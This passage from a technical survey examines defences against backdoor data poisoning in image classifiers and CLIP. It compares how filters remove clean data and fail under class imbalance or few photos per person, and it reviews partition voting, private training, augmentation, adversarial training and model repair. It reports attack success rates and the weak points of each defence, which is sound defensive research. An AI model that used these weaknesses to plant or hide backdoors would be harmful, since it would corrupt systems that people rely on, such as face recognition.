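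However, the figures for a single class are noisy, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class and Tiny ImageNet has 50. One image therefore changes the accuracy by one or two points. Training on perfectly filtered data also gave higher accuracy on the target class than training on the original data, by 2.5 to 6.2 points, although the filtering cannot have left more clean images of that class than the original data had.

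A filter can greatly reduce accuracy on the target class while barely changing overall accuracy, as the random control shows. On CIFAR-100, the control's accuracy was only 0.3 points below that of perfect filtering overall, but 15 points below on the target class. Random removal deleted many clean images from that class and left much of the poison, and the attack still succeeded on 66.5% of triggered images.

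### Filtering data that contains no poison

A defender who filters every dataset as a precaution will often filter unpoisoned ones. SCR's class screening left unpoisoned datasets intact, but other methods always remove something. Spectral signatures, for example, removes a fixed quota of samples from each class.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters collections of images with captions or other text. It uses public pretrained networks to compute six measurements for each image-text pair, including how often a phrase recurs across the collection and whether similar images have similar texts. It then ranks the pairs in several ways, looks for those near the top of several rankings, and estimates from the data how many to remove. Across 19 attacks, it found an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and removed 5.4% of the clean ones.

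Li and colleagues also ran it on data without poison. It removed 5.0% of CC3M, a collection of web images and captions, 10.0% of the training images in COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and 5.0% of COCO's validation images. They then mixed equal numbers of pairs from these three sources and a fourth, CIRR, and TraceGuard removed 20.0% of the mixture. The losses were very uneven:

| Source within the mixture | Clean pairs removed |
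|---|---|
| CC3M | 41.4% |
| CIRR | 25.8% |
| COCO, training images | 7.1% |
| COCO, validation images | 5.7% |

TraceGuard removed eight times as large a share of CC3M's clean pairs when CC3M was mixed with COCO as when it was filtered alone. TraceGuard compares each pair with the rest of the collection, and web captions probably look unusual beside COCO's more uniform descriptions. It also removed clean pairs by mistake when several measurements agreed. In CC3M alone, it removed 43.5% of the clean pairs that ranked in the most suspicious tenth on at least three measurements.

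TraceGuard removes clean data partly because, when no group of pairs stands out clearly, it removes the smallest fraction in a preset list instead of removing nothing. When Li and colleagues tested it against one attack, it removed 10% of the collection, all of it clean, and missed every poisoned pair at each of the four poisoning rates they tried below 5%.

A single test on clean data is weak evidence that a filter will not remove clean data. The false alarms that Tamang found on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 appeared in two of five runs that differed only in random seed.

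### Classes of very different sizes

CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in every class, but many real datasets do not. Lin and colleagues tested how detectors perform when class sizes differ. They kept one class of handwritten digits at full size and cut the other nine to the same smaller size. The poisoned images came from the small classes and were labelled as the large one. The table shows TPR and FPR as the large class grew relative to the others.

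| Largest class relative to the others | Activation clustering | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 61.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 38.0% | 98.9% / 17.5% |
| 10 times | 57.2% / 8.9% | 97.5% / 53.1% | 100% / 56.8% |
| 100 times | 31.5% / 0.8% | 33.3% / 52.7% | 100% / 84.3% |
| 200 times | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0.2% |

The low FPRs in the last row are no achievement, since the detectors flagged almost nothing.

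Activation clustering fails when the target class is much larger than the others, because the poison becomes a tiny part of that class. Suppose 0.3% of the training set is poisoned, a rate Lin and colleagues used in a related test. In a balanced set of 60,000 digits, that is 180 images, or about 3% of the target class. If the target class is 200 times the size of each other class, it makes up nearly the whole dataset, so the same rate means about 18 poisoned images in a class of roughly 6,000, or 0.3%. By the earlier 2-means calculation, clustering could then separate the poisoned images from the clean ones only if their averages were about 15 standard deviations apart, compared with about five in the balanced set.

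At a class-imbalance ratio of 200, each small class contains about 30 images, too few to estimate reliably how clean samples vary. Detectors that compare classes or apply one threshold to all of them therefore have a reliable estimate for only one of the ten classes.

SCALE-UP brightens each image and flags it if the model's prediction stays the same. Lin and colleagues explain that a model trained on very unequal classes tends to predict the largest class, and keeps doing so when clean images are brightened. The FPR fits this explanation well up to a ratio of 100. At ratios of 2, 10 and 100, the largest class makes up about 18%, 53% and 92% of the data, and the FPR was 17.5%, 56.8% and 84.3%. SCALE-UP may therefore have flagged most of the clean images in the largest class and few others. The explanation does not account for the last row, where SCALE-UP stopped flagging anything.

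Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks. The table gives average TPR and FPR, with each attack weighted equally.

| Detector | Balanced classes | Largest class 100 times the others |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 65% / 8% | 24% / 8% |
| Activation clustering | 66% / 11% | 15% / 2% |
| Confusion training | 83% / 10% | 4% / 6% |
| SCALE-UP | 79% / 21% | 53% / 29% |
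| RPP | 95% / 9% | 71% / 13% |

Confusion training fails because a model trained on data with one dominant class predicts that class for nearly everything, so the class's clean images look as suspicious as the poisoned ones. RPP does better because it scores each image separately and sets its threshold from trusted samples, but it still missed more than a quarter of the poisoned images.

Its 13% FPR also does not measure how the lost images were spread across classes. At this ratio, the large class has 5,000 clean images and the other nine have 50 each. A filter that deleted only the 450 images in the small classes would have an FPR of 8%, but the retrained model could not recognise nine of its ten classes. When classes differ in size, a defender therefore needs the FPR for each class.

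### Which samples filters remove

Filtering might also remove rare kinds of clean samples within a class. *FairOD* (2020), a paper on fairness in outlier detection, argues that outlier detectors risk flagging members of minority groups because they are built to find statistically rare samples, and minority groups are rare by definition.

In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection*, Livanos and Davidson (2024) measured how unevenly two anomaly detectors flag photographs of faces. Both are general detectors, not backdoor filters. One flags images that a network cannot compress and reconstruct well, and the other flags images far from a single central point. The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and Labeled Faces in the Wild, which covers a wider range of public figures. For each of 111 attributes, such as wearing a hat, they took the flagging rates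 for people with and without it and divided the higher rate by the lower.

In more than 70% of the comparisons, the ratio was below 1.2, so the detectors flagged most groups at similar rates. But with the reconstruction detector on CelebA, the ratio was 1.6 for glasses, 1.6 for hats and 3.2 for beards. Livanos and Davidson confirm that this detector flagged people with beards more often, which the ratio alone does not show. About 17% of the people in that sample had beards. If a filter with the same bias removed 5% of all photographs, it would remove about 12% of those with beards and less than 4% of the rest.

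The bias did not carry over reliably to the other collection, where the same detector had a ratio of only 1.06 for beards. Rarity was also the weakest of the four explanations Livanos and Davidson tested. Unequal flagging correlated most strongly with how hard a group's images were to compress, then with variation in the background and errors in the attribute labels. A defender therefore cannot predict which groups will lose photographs just by counting their members.

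A group can also have a high share of mistaken flags because it contains few true outliers. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) describes a simulation that removed some of the true outliers from one group. The detectors still flagged a larger share of that group than were true outliers, so their precision there fell. Poison from a backdoor attack is often concentrated in one class, and every flag in a group without poison is a mistake.

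Evidence on how such losses affect a trained model is limited. In *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) applied two data filters to unpoisoned census records. A nearest-neighbour filter lowered the classifier's accuracy from 81.1% to 79.4% and widened the gap between its true positive rates for women and men from 3.8 to 4.8 percentage points. The other filter, SEVER, which looks for unusual gradients, slightly improved both figures.

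Xu and colleagues propose searching for poison separately in each group within each class, then using trusted data to check whether removing the suspected samples helps. This compares members of a small group with one another instead of with the majority. But splitting the data makes every estimate less reliable, and the defender has to know who belongs to which group.

TraceGuard's results on the mixed collection are the most direct evidence that a poison filter can treat groups unequally, although these groups were data sources, not people.

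### What the removed samples were worth

A high FPR matters less if the model did not need the clean samples that were removed. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, filtered training data for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. They used 2.3 million pairs from CC3M. An attack triggered by a small patch reached an ASR of 100% with only 0.01% of the pairs poisoned, or about 230.

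Their detector exploits this rarity by drawing random batches of the data and comparing each image's distance to its nearest neighbours with the distances around those neighbours. In a batch of 1,024, a poisoned image has about a 90% chance of being the only poisoned one. Its neighbours are then all clean and relatively far away, so it stands out. In the whole dataset, the poisoned images would lie close together and could pass the test.

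Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retrained the model from scratch. The attack success rate fell below 1% for most triggers, and clean accuracy hardly changed. In the patch attack, the filter removed about 230,000 pairs, of which at most 230 were poisoned, so its precision was at most 0.1%.

When they ranked CC3M's own images by outlier score and inspected the top ones, they found many that were useless for training. Some were placeholders stating that an image was no longer available, still paired with the original caption. They also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption. A trigger pattern recovered from their own model for this caption worked on 92.4% of test images, and one recovered from a publicly released model worked on 98.9%. The pictures had probably created a backdoor by accident. If an evaluation counts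 only deliberate poison, these images are false positives, even though a developer would want to remove them.

This result may not apply to carefully collected data, which contains fewer broken or duplicated images. Overall accuracy can also hide the loss of rare subjects, as the random control on CIFAR-100 showed. But SCR's results suggest that curated data has some redundancy too. By the earlier estimate, SCR removed about 40% of the target class's clean images on CIFAR-100, and accuracy on that class was only 3.6 points lower than with perfect filtering.

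Removing clean data can also strengthen an attack if some of the poison remains. In one attack that Li and colleagues investigated, TraceGuard found 91% of the poisoned pairs but did not stop the attack. The attack success rate was 81.2% without a filter and 79.0% when they removed only the poison that TraceGuard detected. When they also removed the clean pairs it had flagged, the rate rose to 91.7%. Removing the same number of clean pairs at random, and no poison, raised it to 94.4%. In both cases, the remaining poison made up a larger share of the data. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

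Filtering can lower accuracy even when it removes no clean samples. When Li and colleagues removed all the poison from another attack and kept every clean sample, clean accuracy still fell from 90.2% to 69.5%. With TraceGuard, which also removed clean samples, it was 72.0%. Anyone comparing the filtered model only with the unfiltered one would have wrongly attributed the whole drop to false positives.

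### Deleting, relabelling and repairing

A defender can delete a flagged sample, relabel it, or alter the image to remove a possible trigger. DataElixir, an earlier defence that Li and colleagues describe, reconstructs suspect images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and relabels them. Direct comparisons of the three responses on the same flagged samples appear to be lacking, but their main effects follow from what each one changes.

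| Response | Clean sample flagged by mistake | Dirty-label poison | Clean-label poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Loss of one correct example | No poison left | No poison left |
| Relabel | No loss if the label stays the same, otherwise a new labelling error | Triggered image with its true label, which weakens the backdoor | No change, so the trigger still has the target label |
| Repair the image | Possible loss of detail | Mislabelled image without a trigger | Usable clean example |

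Relabelling can save most of the wrongly flagged data. If a model with 95% accuracy relabelled the 970 clean images in the opening example, about 920 would keep their correct labels and about 50 would get wrong ones, whereas deletion would lose all 970. But flagged images tend to be unusual, so the model would probably make more mistakes on them. It would also tend to mislabel images as members of large classes. A wrong label can do more harm than a missing image. The model must also be free of the backdoor, or it will give triggered images the target label again.

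Repair keeps the sample and its label, which matters most when a class has few images to spare. The damage to clean data depends on how well the repair tool distinguishes a trigger from real content. A tool that removes glasses from photographs of faces, for example, would also remove them from people who always wear them. If the tool leaves part of the trigger in place, the poison remains in the training set. Dirty-label samples also need a new label, since a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is still mislabelled after the trigger is removed.

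A person could review the flagged samples before the defender changes anything. This is feasible for the roughly 1,470 images in the opening example, but checking the 230,000 pairs that Huang and colleagues removed would be a much larger job. Reviewers could return most ordinary clean images to the training set and would recognise many wrong labels. They would also return much of the clean-label poison, since even professional annotators missed most of it in the test that Han and colleagues cite.

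## Defences that do not identify poisoned samples, and their cost in accuracy

Some defences avoid the losses from filtering by keeping every sample and either limiting how much a few samples can change the model or repairing the model after training. Accuracy can still fall, because these methods also weaken what the model learns from clean samples.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

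Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into $k$ parts and train one model on each. All $k$ models vote on every input. They assign each sample to a part using a number computed from that sample alone, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding or deleting one sample never moves another. They also fix the training order and random seeds.

One added or deleted sample therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote. Suppose the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$. At worst, a poisoned sample moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The result cannot change as long as the number of added or deleted samples, $m$, satisfies

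$$m \le \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - \tau}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\tau$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose $k$ is 50, and 30 models classify an image as a stop sign, 11 as a speed-limit sign and 9 as something else. The gap between the top two classes is 19 votes, so the vote tolerates nine poisoned samples. Nine could narrow the result to 21 against 20, and a tenth could reverse it. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because it deletes the original and adds a new sample, possibly in another part, so the vote tolerates only four altered images.

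Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that this guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee depends on the vote margin for the input with the trigger on it. Sunglasses that hide part of a face may reduce that margin even when no training data is poisoned, because fewer models vote for the right answer.

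The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The tolerance is the largest number of samples that can be added or deleted with at least half of all test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Training data | Parts ($k$) | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
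| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

More parts allow a larger margin in principle, since the tolerance cannot exceed $k/2$. But each model then has less data and makes more mistakes, which spreads the votes over more classes. On digits, which are easy to learn from a few examples, the larger margin outweighs this drawback. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowers both accuracy and tolerance. Even with 50 parts, the defence guarantees protection against only nine added images out of 50,000, whereas most of the attacks in earlier sections used between 150 and 5,000.

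A variant does much better if the attacker can change only labels, because each model can then learn from all the images while using labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, it reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. But most backdoor attacks also change the images, so this guarantee would cover only unusual cases, such as an attacker who relabels photographs of people already wearing sunglasses.

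### Partition voting on a larger dataset

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model was right 52.5% of the time, but accuracy fell to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with sixteen. Accuracy fell less on the easier task of including the right class among the top 100 guesses, from 97.0% with a single model to 83.2% with sixteen parts.

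They suggest estimating the largest usable number of parts, $k$, by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of samples a model needs to reach the desired accuracy. If 10,000 of 50,000 images are enough, the defender can use five parts, which guarantees protection against at most two added images. The rule allows only a few parts when a face collection has only a few photographs of each person.

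Computing time is less of an obstacle. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for the smaller parts, and training all sixteen took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single model. But classifying images took about six times as long as with the single model.

They also measured the ASR with far more poisoned images than the guarantee covers. With sixteen parts, the guarantee covers at most eight added images or four altered ones.

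| Trigger | Poisoned images | ASR, one model | ASR, 3 parts | ASR, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 patch | 32 | 70.3% | 54.2% | 22.5% |
| 16×16 patch | 128 | 95.0% | 90.8% | 83.5% |
| 16×16 patch | 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| One pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 15.5% | 0.4% |
| One pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 75.0% | 2.1% |

Splitting the data leaves the poisoning rate in each part unchanged but reduces the number of poisoned images each model trains on. With 1,281 poisoned images and sixteen parts, each model gets about 80, which is too few to learn a one-pixel trigger. Even 384 were too few for the single model. The large patch is much easier to learn, and eight poisoned images per model were enough for an attack success rate of 83.5%.

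Later work has improved the guarantee without removing the basic limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each sample in several models in a way that raises the certified tolerance. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper bound on the amount of poison any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of that bound, provided the models learn from as little data as possible. Further gains would have to come mostly from models that need fewer examples.

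### Differentially private training

Differential privacy was developed to protect personal data, so that nobody can tell from a model whether it was trained on a particular person's record. Such a model hardly depends on any single record, and therefore on any single poisoned sample.

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes how the network learns from each batch of $B$ samples. Ordinary training averages their gradients, the corrections that each sample calls for. DP-SGD first shortens every gradient $g_i$ longer than a limit $C$, then adds random noise:

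$$\tilde g = \frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\left\{1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right\} + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2C^2 I)\right).$$

A mislabelled sample normally produces a large correction, but after clipping it can contribute at most $C$ to the sum, and noise of comparable size partly hides that contribution.

The resulting guarantee compares models trained with and without one sample. For any outcome, such as "the model assigns this triggered face to Ben", the probability can grow by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise. (The usual definition also allows a small extra probability of failure.) With $m$ poisoned samples, the factor applies $m$ times:

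$$P_{\text{poisoned}} \le e^{m\varepsilon}\, P_{\text{clean}}.$$

If the outcome has a probability of 1% after clean training and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, one poisoned sample can raise it to at most 1.1%, and 20 can raise it to at most 7.4%. For 50 samples the formula gives 148%, which sets no limit because a probability cannot exceed 100%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, five samples are enough to give the same result.

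The available measurements are for a targeted attack without a trigger, so they are only indirect evidence about backdoors. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) reports attacks on CIFAR-10 models with 1% of the data poisoned. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 90% of runs and clean accuracy was 92.1%. Adding a little noise to the gradients reduced the success rate to 77% and accuracy to 91.3%. Five times as much noise reduced the success rate to 1%, but accuracy fell to 81.6%. An attack adapted to the defence still succeeded in 40% of runs at the higher noise level.

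Small groups are likely to lose more accuracy than average. In one pass through the data, 57 photographs can contribute at most $57C$, whether they are poisoned or show a rare subject, while a class of 5,000 can contribute up to $5{,}000C$ against the same noise. The model also tends to get rare kinds of sample wrong, so their gradients are longer and clipping shortens them more. A setting strong enough to suppress 57 poisoned photographs would therefore also make it hard for the model to learn a clean class of that size.

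### Strong data augmentation

Most image models train on slightly altered copies of each picture, for example flipped or shifted ones. Borgnia and colleagues tested whether stronger alterations disrupt poisoning. Mixup blends two whole images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image $x_j$ into another, $x_i$, and mixes the labels in proportion to area:

$$\tilde x = M \odot x_i + (1-M)\odot x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j,$$

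where $M$ is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside it, and $\lambda$ is the share of the picture that comes from $x_i$. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) goes further and presents augmentations that are themselves differentially private.

The backdoor test used a single kind of trigger, a 4×4-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 images whose labels were correct.

| Training | ASR, whole target class poisoned | Clean accuracy | ASR, 10% of target class poisoned | Clean accuracy |
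|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

CutMix often cuts the trigger patch apart or pastes it into a picture of something else, while mixup leaves the whole patch visible but fainter. Borgnia and colleagues report that CutMix raises clean accuracy by nine percentage points when every training image of one class has the patch, but by one point when 10% of the class is poisoned. Most of the nine-point gain probably comes from repairing damage done by the attack, because a model that has only seen the class with the patch may not recognise it without the patch, and that class is a tenth of the test set.

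A backdoor with an ASR of 23% still works. A faint overlay or a frequency-based trigger covers the whole picture, so cutting out a rectangle would leave much of the trigger in place, and the test does not show whether augmentation works against glasses or other objects. The claim that augmentation avoids the trade-off is also too strong for the attack without a trigger. The two augmentations that cut its success rate from 90% to 5% lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 87.5% and 86.1%. The augmentations that kept accuracy above 91% left the success rate at 45% or more.

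### Adversarial training can make backdoors easier to plant

Adversarial training protects a model against inputs that an attacker has changed slightly at test time. During training, it replaces each image with the most damaging version within a small distance $r$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r} \ell(\theta;\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i).$$

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that such a model responds to triggers instead of ignoring them. They put a small coloured patch on correctly labelled images of the target class, an attack that often fails under ordinary training. They poisoned 5% of the training images, which on CIFAR-10 is half of the target class.

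| Training data | ASR, ordinary training | ASR, adversarial training | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, adversarial training raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 15.2% to 88.9%. Weng and colleagues explain that adversarial training discourages the model from using the faint, fragile patterns that ordinary models rely on heavily. The model then depends more on features that survive small changes, such as a solid patch that always appears with the same label.

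Activation clustering and spectral signatures also did badly on these models. On CIFAR-10 they detected 48% to 50% of the poison at a 5% poisoning rate and about 10% at a 1% rate. Those figures match the poisoned share of the target class, so the filters did no better than picking images at random. The filters mostly did better in the comparison runs, but those runs used wrong labels as well as ordinary training, so adversarial training may not be the only reason for the difference.

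The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The paper's NeurIPS (2020) meta-review treats it as evidence that robust models more readily learn triggers consistent with the class label, and recommends building the paper around that claim. The kind of adversarial training also matters. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that training against spatial changes to the image, instead of small changes to pixel values, gives notable protection against patch triggers. They also propose a hybrid approach for other kinds of trigger. But *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that adversarial training did not reduce the ASR of a backdoor called Grond on any of three networks.

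### Repairing the finished model

Repair methods start from a trained model and, in most cases, a small set of trusted samples. Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, assumes that neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs are the most likely to be used by the backdoor. The defender runs clean samples through the network, removes the least active neurons until accuracy has dropped by a chosen amount, then briefly retrains the remaining network on clean data to recover some of the lost accuracy.

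Qi and colleagues tested the pruning step on CIFAR-10 against two ordinary attacks and the two they designed to weaken latent separability. They compared it with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, and with neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data and then trains the original to imitate the copy. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), then clean accuracy.

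| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 99.9% / 91.5% | 88.9% / 80.7% | 1.7% / 90.3% | 3.1% / 83.1% |
| Ordinary overlay | 89.0% / 91.7% | 78.1% / 81.1% | 87.5% / 91.9% | 4.9% / 80.8% |
| Designed patches | 97.5% / 91.5% | 99.5% / 80.9% | 2.2% / 89.2% | 19.5% / 81.3% |
| Designed overlay | 76.5% / 91.6% | 77.5% / 76.9% | 72.4% / 91.5% | 9.5% / 81.2% |

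Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by more than ten points and left every backdoor working. Neural Cleanse lowered accuracy only slightly and was effective against patches, which are small enough to reconstruct, but did almost nothing against overlays. Distillation weakened all four backdoors but lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points.

Weng and colleagues found that reconstructing the trigger also worked on the adversarially trained models, reducing the attack success rate from 99.9% to 0% on CIFAR-10 and from 65.4% to 1.1% on ImageNet. A defender who needs adversarial training for other reasons can therefore still remove simple backdoors afterwards.

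### Prototype-guided repair

Amula, Samavedam and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, use the direction in which a trigger moves an image's representation. They calculate a prototype $P_c$ for each class, essentially the average representation of its clean samples. The arrow from class $c$ to the target class $t$ is

$$V_c = P_t - P_c.$$

A trigger should push images of class $c$ roughly along this arrow, and in the later layers of the networks they examined it did. The method fine-tunes the model on clean samples with an added penalty,

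$$L = L_o + \lambda\,\frac{\nabla L_p\cdot V_c}{\lVert\nabla L_p\rVert\,\lVert V_c\rVert},$$

where $L_o$ is the usual loss and $L_p$ is the squared distance between a sample's representation and its own class prototype. The penalty discourages movement towards the target class. It requires clean samples equal to about 5% of the training set, and the target class, which the defender can estimate with Neural Cleanse. A slower variant treats every class as the target in turn.

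| Data and trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 88.9% | 0.8% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, overlay | 92.9% | 4.9% | 93.1% | 86.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, patch | 94.9% | 18.4% | 57.1% | 48.5% |
| Faces, sunglasses | 86.2% | 5.0% | 93.3% | 71.7% |
| Faces, tattoo | 72.1% | 2.4% | 78.4% | 86.5% |
| Faces, mask | 99.7% | 3.3% | 69.2% | 63.5% |

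The face tests covered ten celebrities per trigger. The sunglasses were real and varied between photographs, while the tattoo came from a single photo filter and the masks came from several. Removing the sunglasses backdoor lowered accuracy by almost 22 points. FT-SAM, another fine-tuning method, kept accuracy at 89.4% but left an attack success rate of 26.0%.

The repair raised accuracy in the tattoo test, but ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean images raised it further, to 92.3%, so the penalty reduced the gain. Amula and colleagues rank defences by a score that gives equal weight to the relative fall in ASR and the share of accuracy kept. The sunglasses repair scores 0.86 out of 1, although the repaired model misidentifies more than a quarter of ordinary faces.

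The method worked against the attack by Xia and colleagues that pulls clean and poisoned representations together during training. For a patch trigger, the attack success rate fell from 98.1% to 0.3% with no loss of accuracy. For a trigger that slightly warps the image, it fell from 93.2% to 0.4%, but accuracy dropped from 85.2% to 74.6%.

### FIRE: correcting the representation in use

In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) correct the model's internal representation of each suspicious input without changing the model's weights. They assume that in at least one layer the trigger shifts the representation of every image in roughly the same direction. Subtracting that shift should restore the answer the model would give without the trigger.

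FIRE estimates the direction from a stream of triggered inputs. In each layer, it compares their average representation with the average for clean images and with the average for blurred, recoloured copies of the same inputs, since such changes tend to damage a trigger more than the real content. With equal weights, the estimated direction is

$$\hat b = \tfrac12(\hat\mu_{\text{trig}} - \hat\mu_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac12(\hat\mu_{\text{trig}} - \hat\mu_{\text{altered}}).$$

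It subtracts $\hat b$ in one layer after another, starting with the earliest, and returns the first answer that differs from the model's original one. It uses 100 clean images by default, though results for most attacks levelled off at about ten.

Ahlers and colleagues report the repaired model's accuracy on triggered images, not its attack success rate (ASR). An accuracy of 64% on these images means an ASR of at most 36%.

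| Data and trigger | ASR before | Triggered images correct, no defence | First image repaired | Tenth image repaired | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 94.5% | 5.3% | 22.6% | 86.2% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, overlay | 99.8% | 0.2% | 25.4% | 64.0% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, warping | 95.8% | 3.9% | 17.6% | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| Traffic signs, patch | 96.1% | 3.7% | 76.5% | 87.0% | 96.1% |
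| Traffic signs, warping | 92.5% | 7.1% | 20.3% | 42.3% | 96.8% |

FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds per image, while ZIP, which cleans the input with an image generator, took about 1.4 seconds. By the tenth image, FIRE was also more accurate than ZIP in all 21 settings. But FIRE is weakest against the first few triggered inputs, and an attacker may need only one to succeed.

FIRE also depends on another detector to pick out the triggered inputs. Clean accuracy is unchanged on inputs that the detector lets through. If the detector flags a clean image that the model had classified correctly, any change FIRE makes to the answer is an error. SCALE-UP, which Ahlers and colleagues suggest using as the detector, wrongly flagged about 21% of clean images on average in tests by Lin and colleagues. When Ahlers and colleagues tested streams in which a fifth of the flagged images were clean, accuracy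 on the triggered images fell by only about four points, but they do not report the effect on the clean ones.

### Guarantees, accuracy and clean data

Only partition voting and differentially private training come with a guarantee, and neither needs clean data. In practice, both guarantees cover far fewer poisoned samples than most attacks on photographs use. The other methods can work against larger attacks, but the evidence for them covers only the triggers researchers have tried.

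| Method | Guarantee | Change in clean accuracy | Clean data required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition voting | Up to half the vote margin, for each input | −17 to −34 points on small ImageNet images | None |
| Differentially private training | Weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned samples | −10 points at the noise level that stopped a basic attack without a trigger | None |
| CutMix | None | +1 point with 10% of the target class poisoned | None |
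| Fine-pruning | None | −11 to −15 points on CIFAR-10 | A small set |
| Prototype-guided repair | None | −22 to +8 points on faces, −2 to −9 in the other tests listed | About 5% of the training set |
| FIRE | None | None on inputs that the detector lets through | 100 images, plus a detector |

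## Why biometric data is harder to clean

Researchers developed most of the defences described so far on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each class, so it hardly matters which images of a class a filter deletes. A biometric system may have only a handful of photographs or recordings of each person, and it must still recognise every person after filtering. The samples also vary in harmless ways that can look much like a trigger. Many deployed systems must recognise people who do not appear in the training data.

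### A few photographs per person

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) contains 13,233 images of 5,749 people, an average of 2.3 each, and about 70% of the people appear only once. Researchers use it mainly to test face recognition systems rather than train them, but a company's enrolment database can easily have similarly few images per person.

Most detectors cannot complete their calculations when each person has only a few photographs. Activation clustering first reduces each representation to ten numbers, which requires finding ten directions along which the photographs differ. Two photographs differ along only one direction and three along at most two, so finding ten takes at least eleven photographs. A defender could skip this step and split the class anyway, but the cluster sizes would be meaningless, because two photographs always split evenly and three always split two to one. Tamang's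 size guard flags the smaller cluster if it holds up to 35% of the class, so it would never flag anyone with two photographs and would always flag one photograph of anyone with three.

Spectral signatures scores each sample by its distance from the class average. If a class has only two images, both are equally far from the average, so they get the same score and the filter cannot rank them. Methods that need a covariance matrix also fail on such small classes. A typical face network represents each image with 512 numbers, so the covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. Three photographs have zero variance in at least 510 of the 512 directions, and whitening would divide by zero there. Deep k-NN removes an image if most of its neighbours have a different label. A person's only photograph has no neighbour with the same label, so this filter would delete the roughly 4,000 people in LFW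 who have one photograph each.

Trusted samples don't solve the problem either. SCR's detection stopped improving at around 30 trusted images per class, which for LFW would mean 172,470 verified photographs, thirteen times the size of the collection. SCAn needs fewer, but its signal is weaker in small classes. Its score includes the factor $n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 450 for a class of 5,000 images with 10% poison but 0.67 for a class of three photographs with one poisoned.

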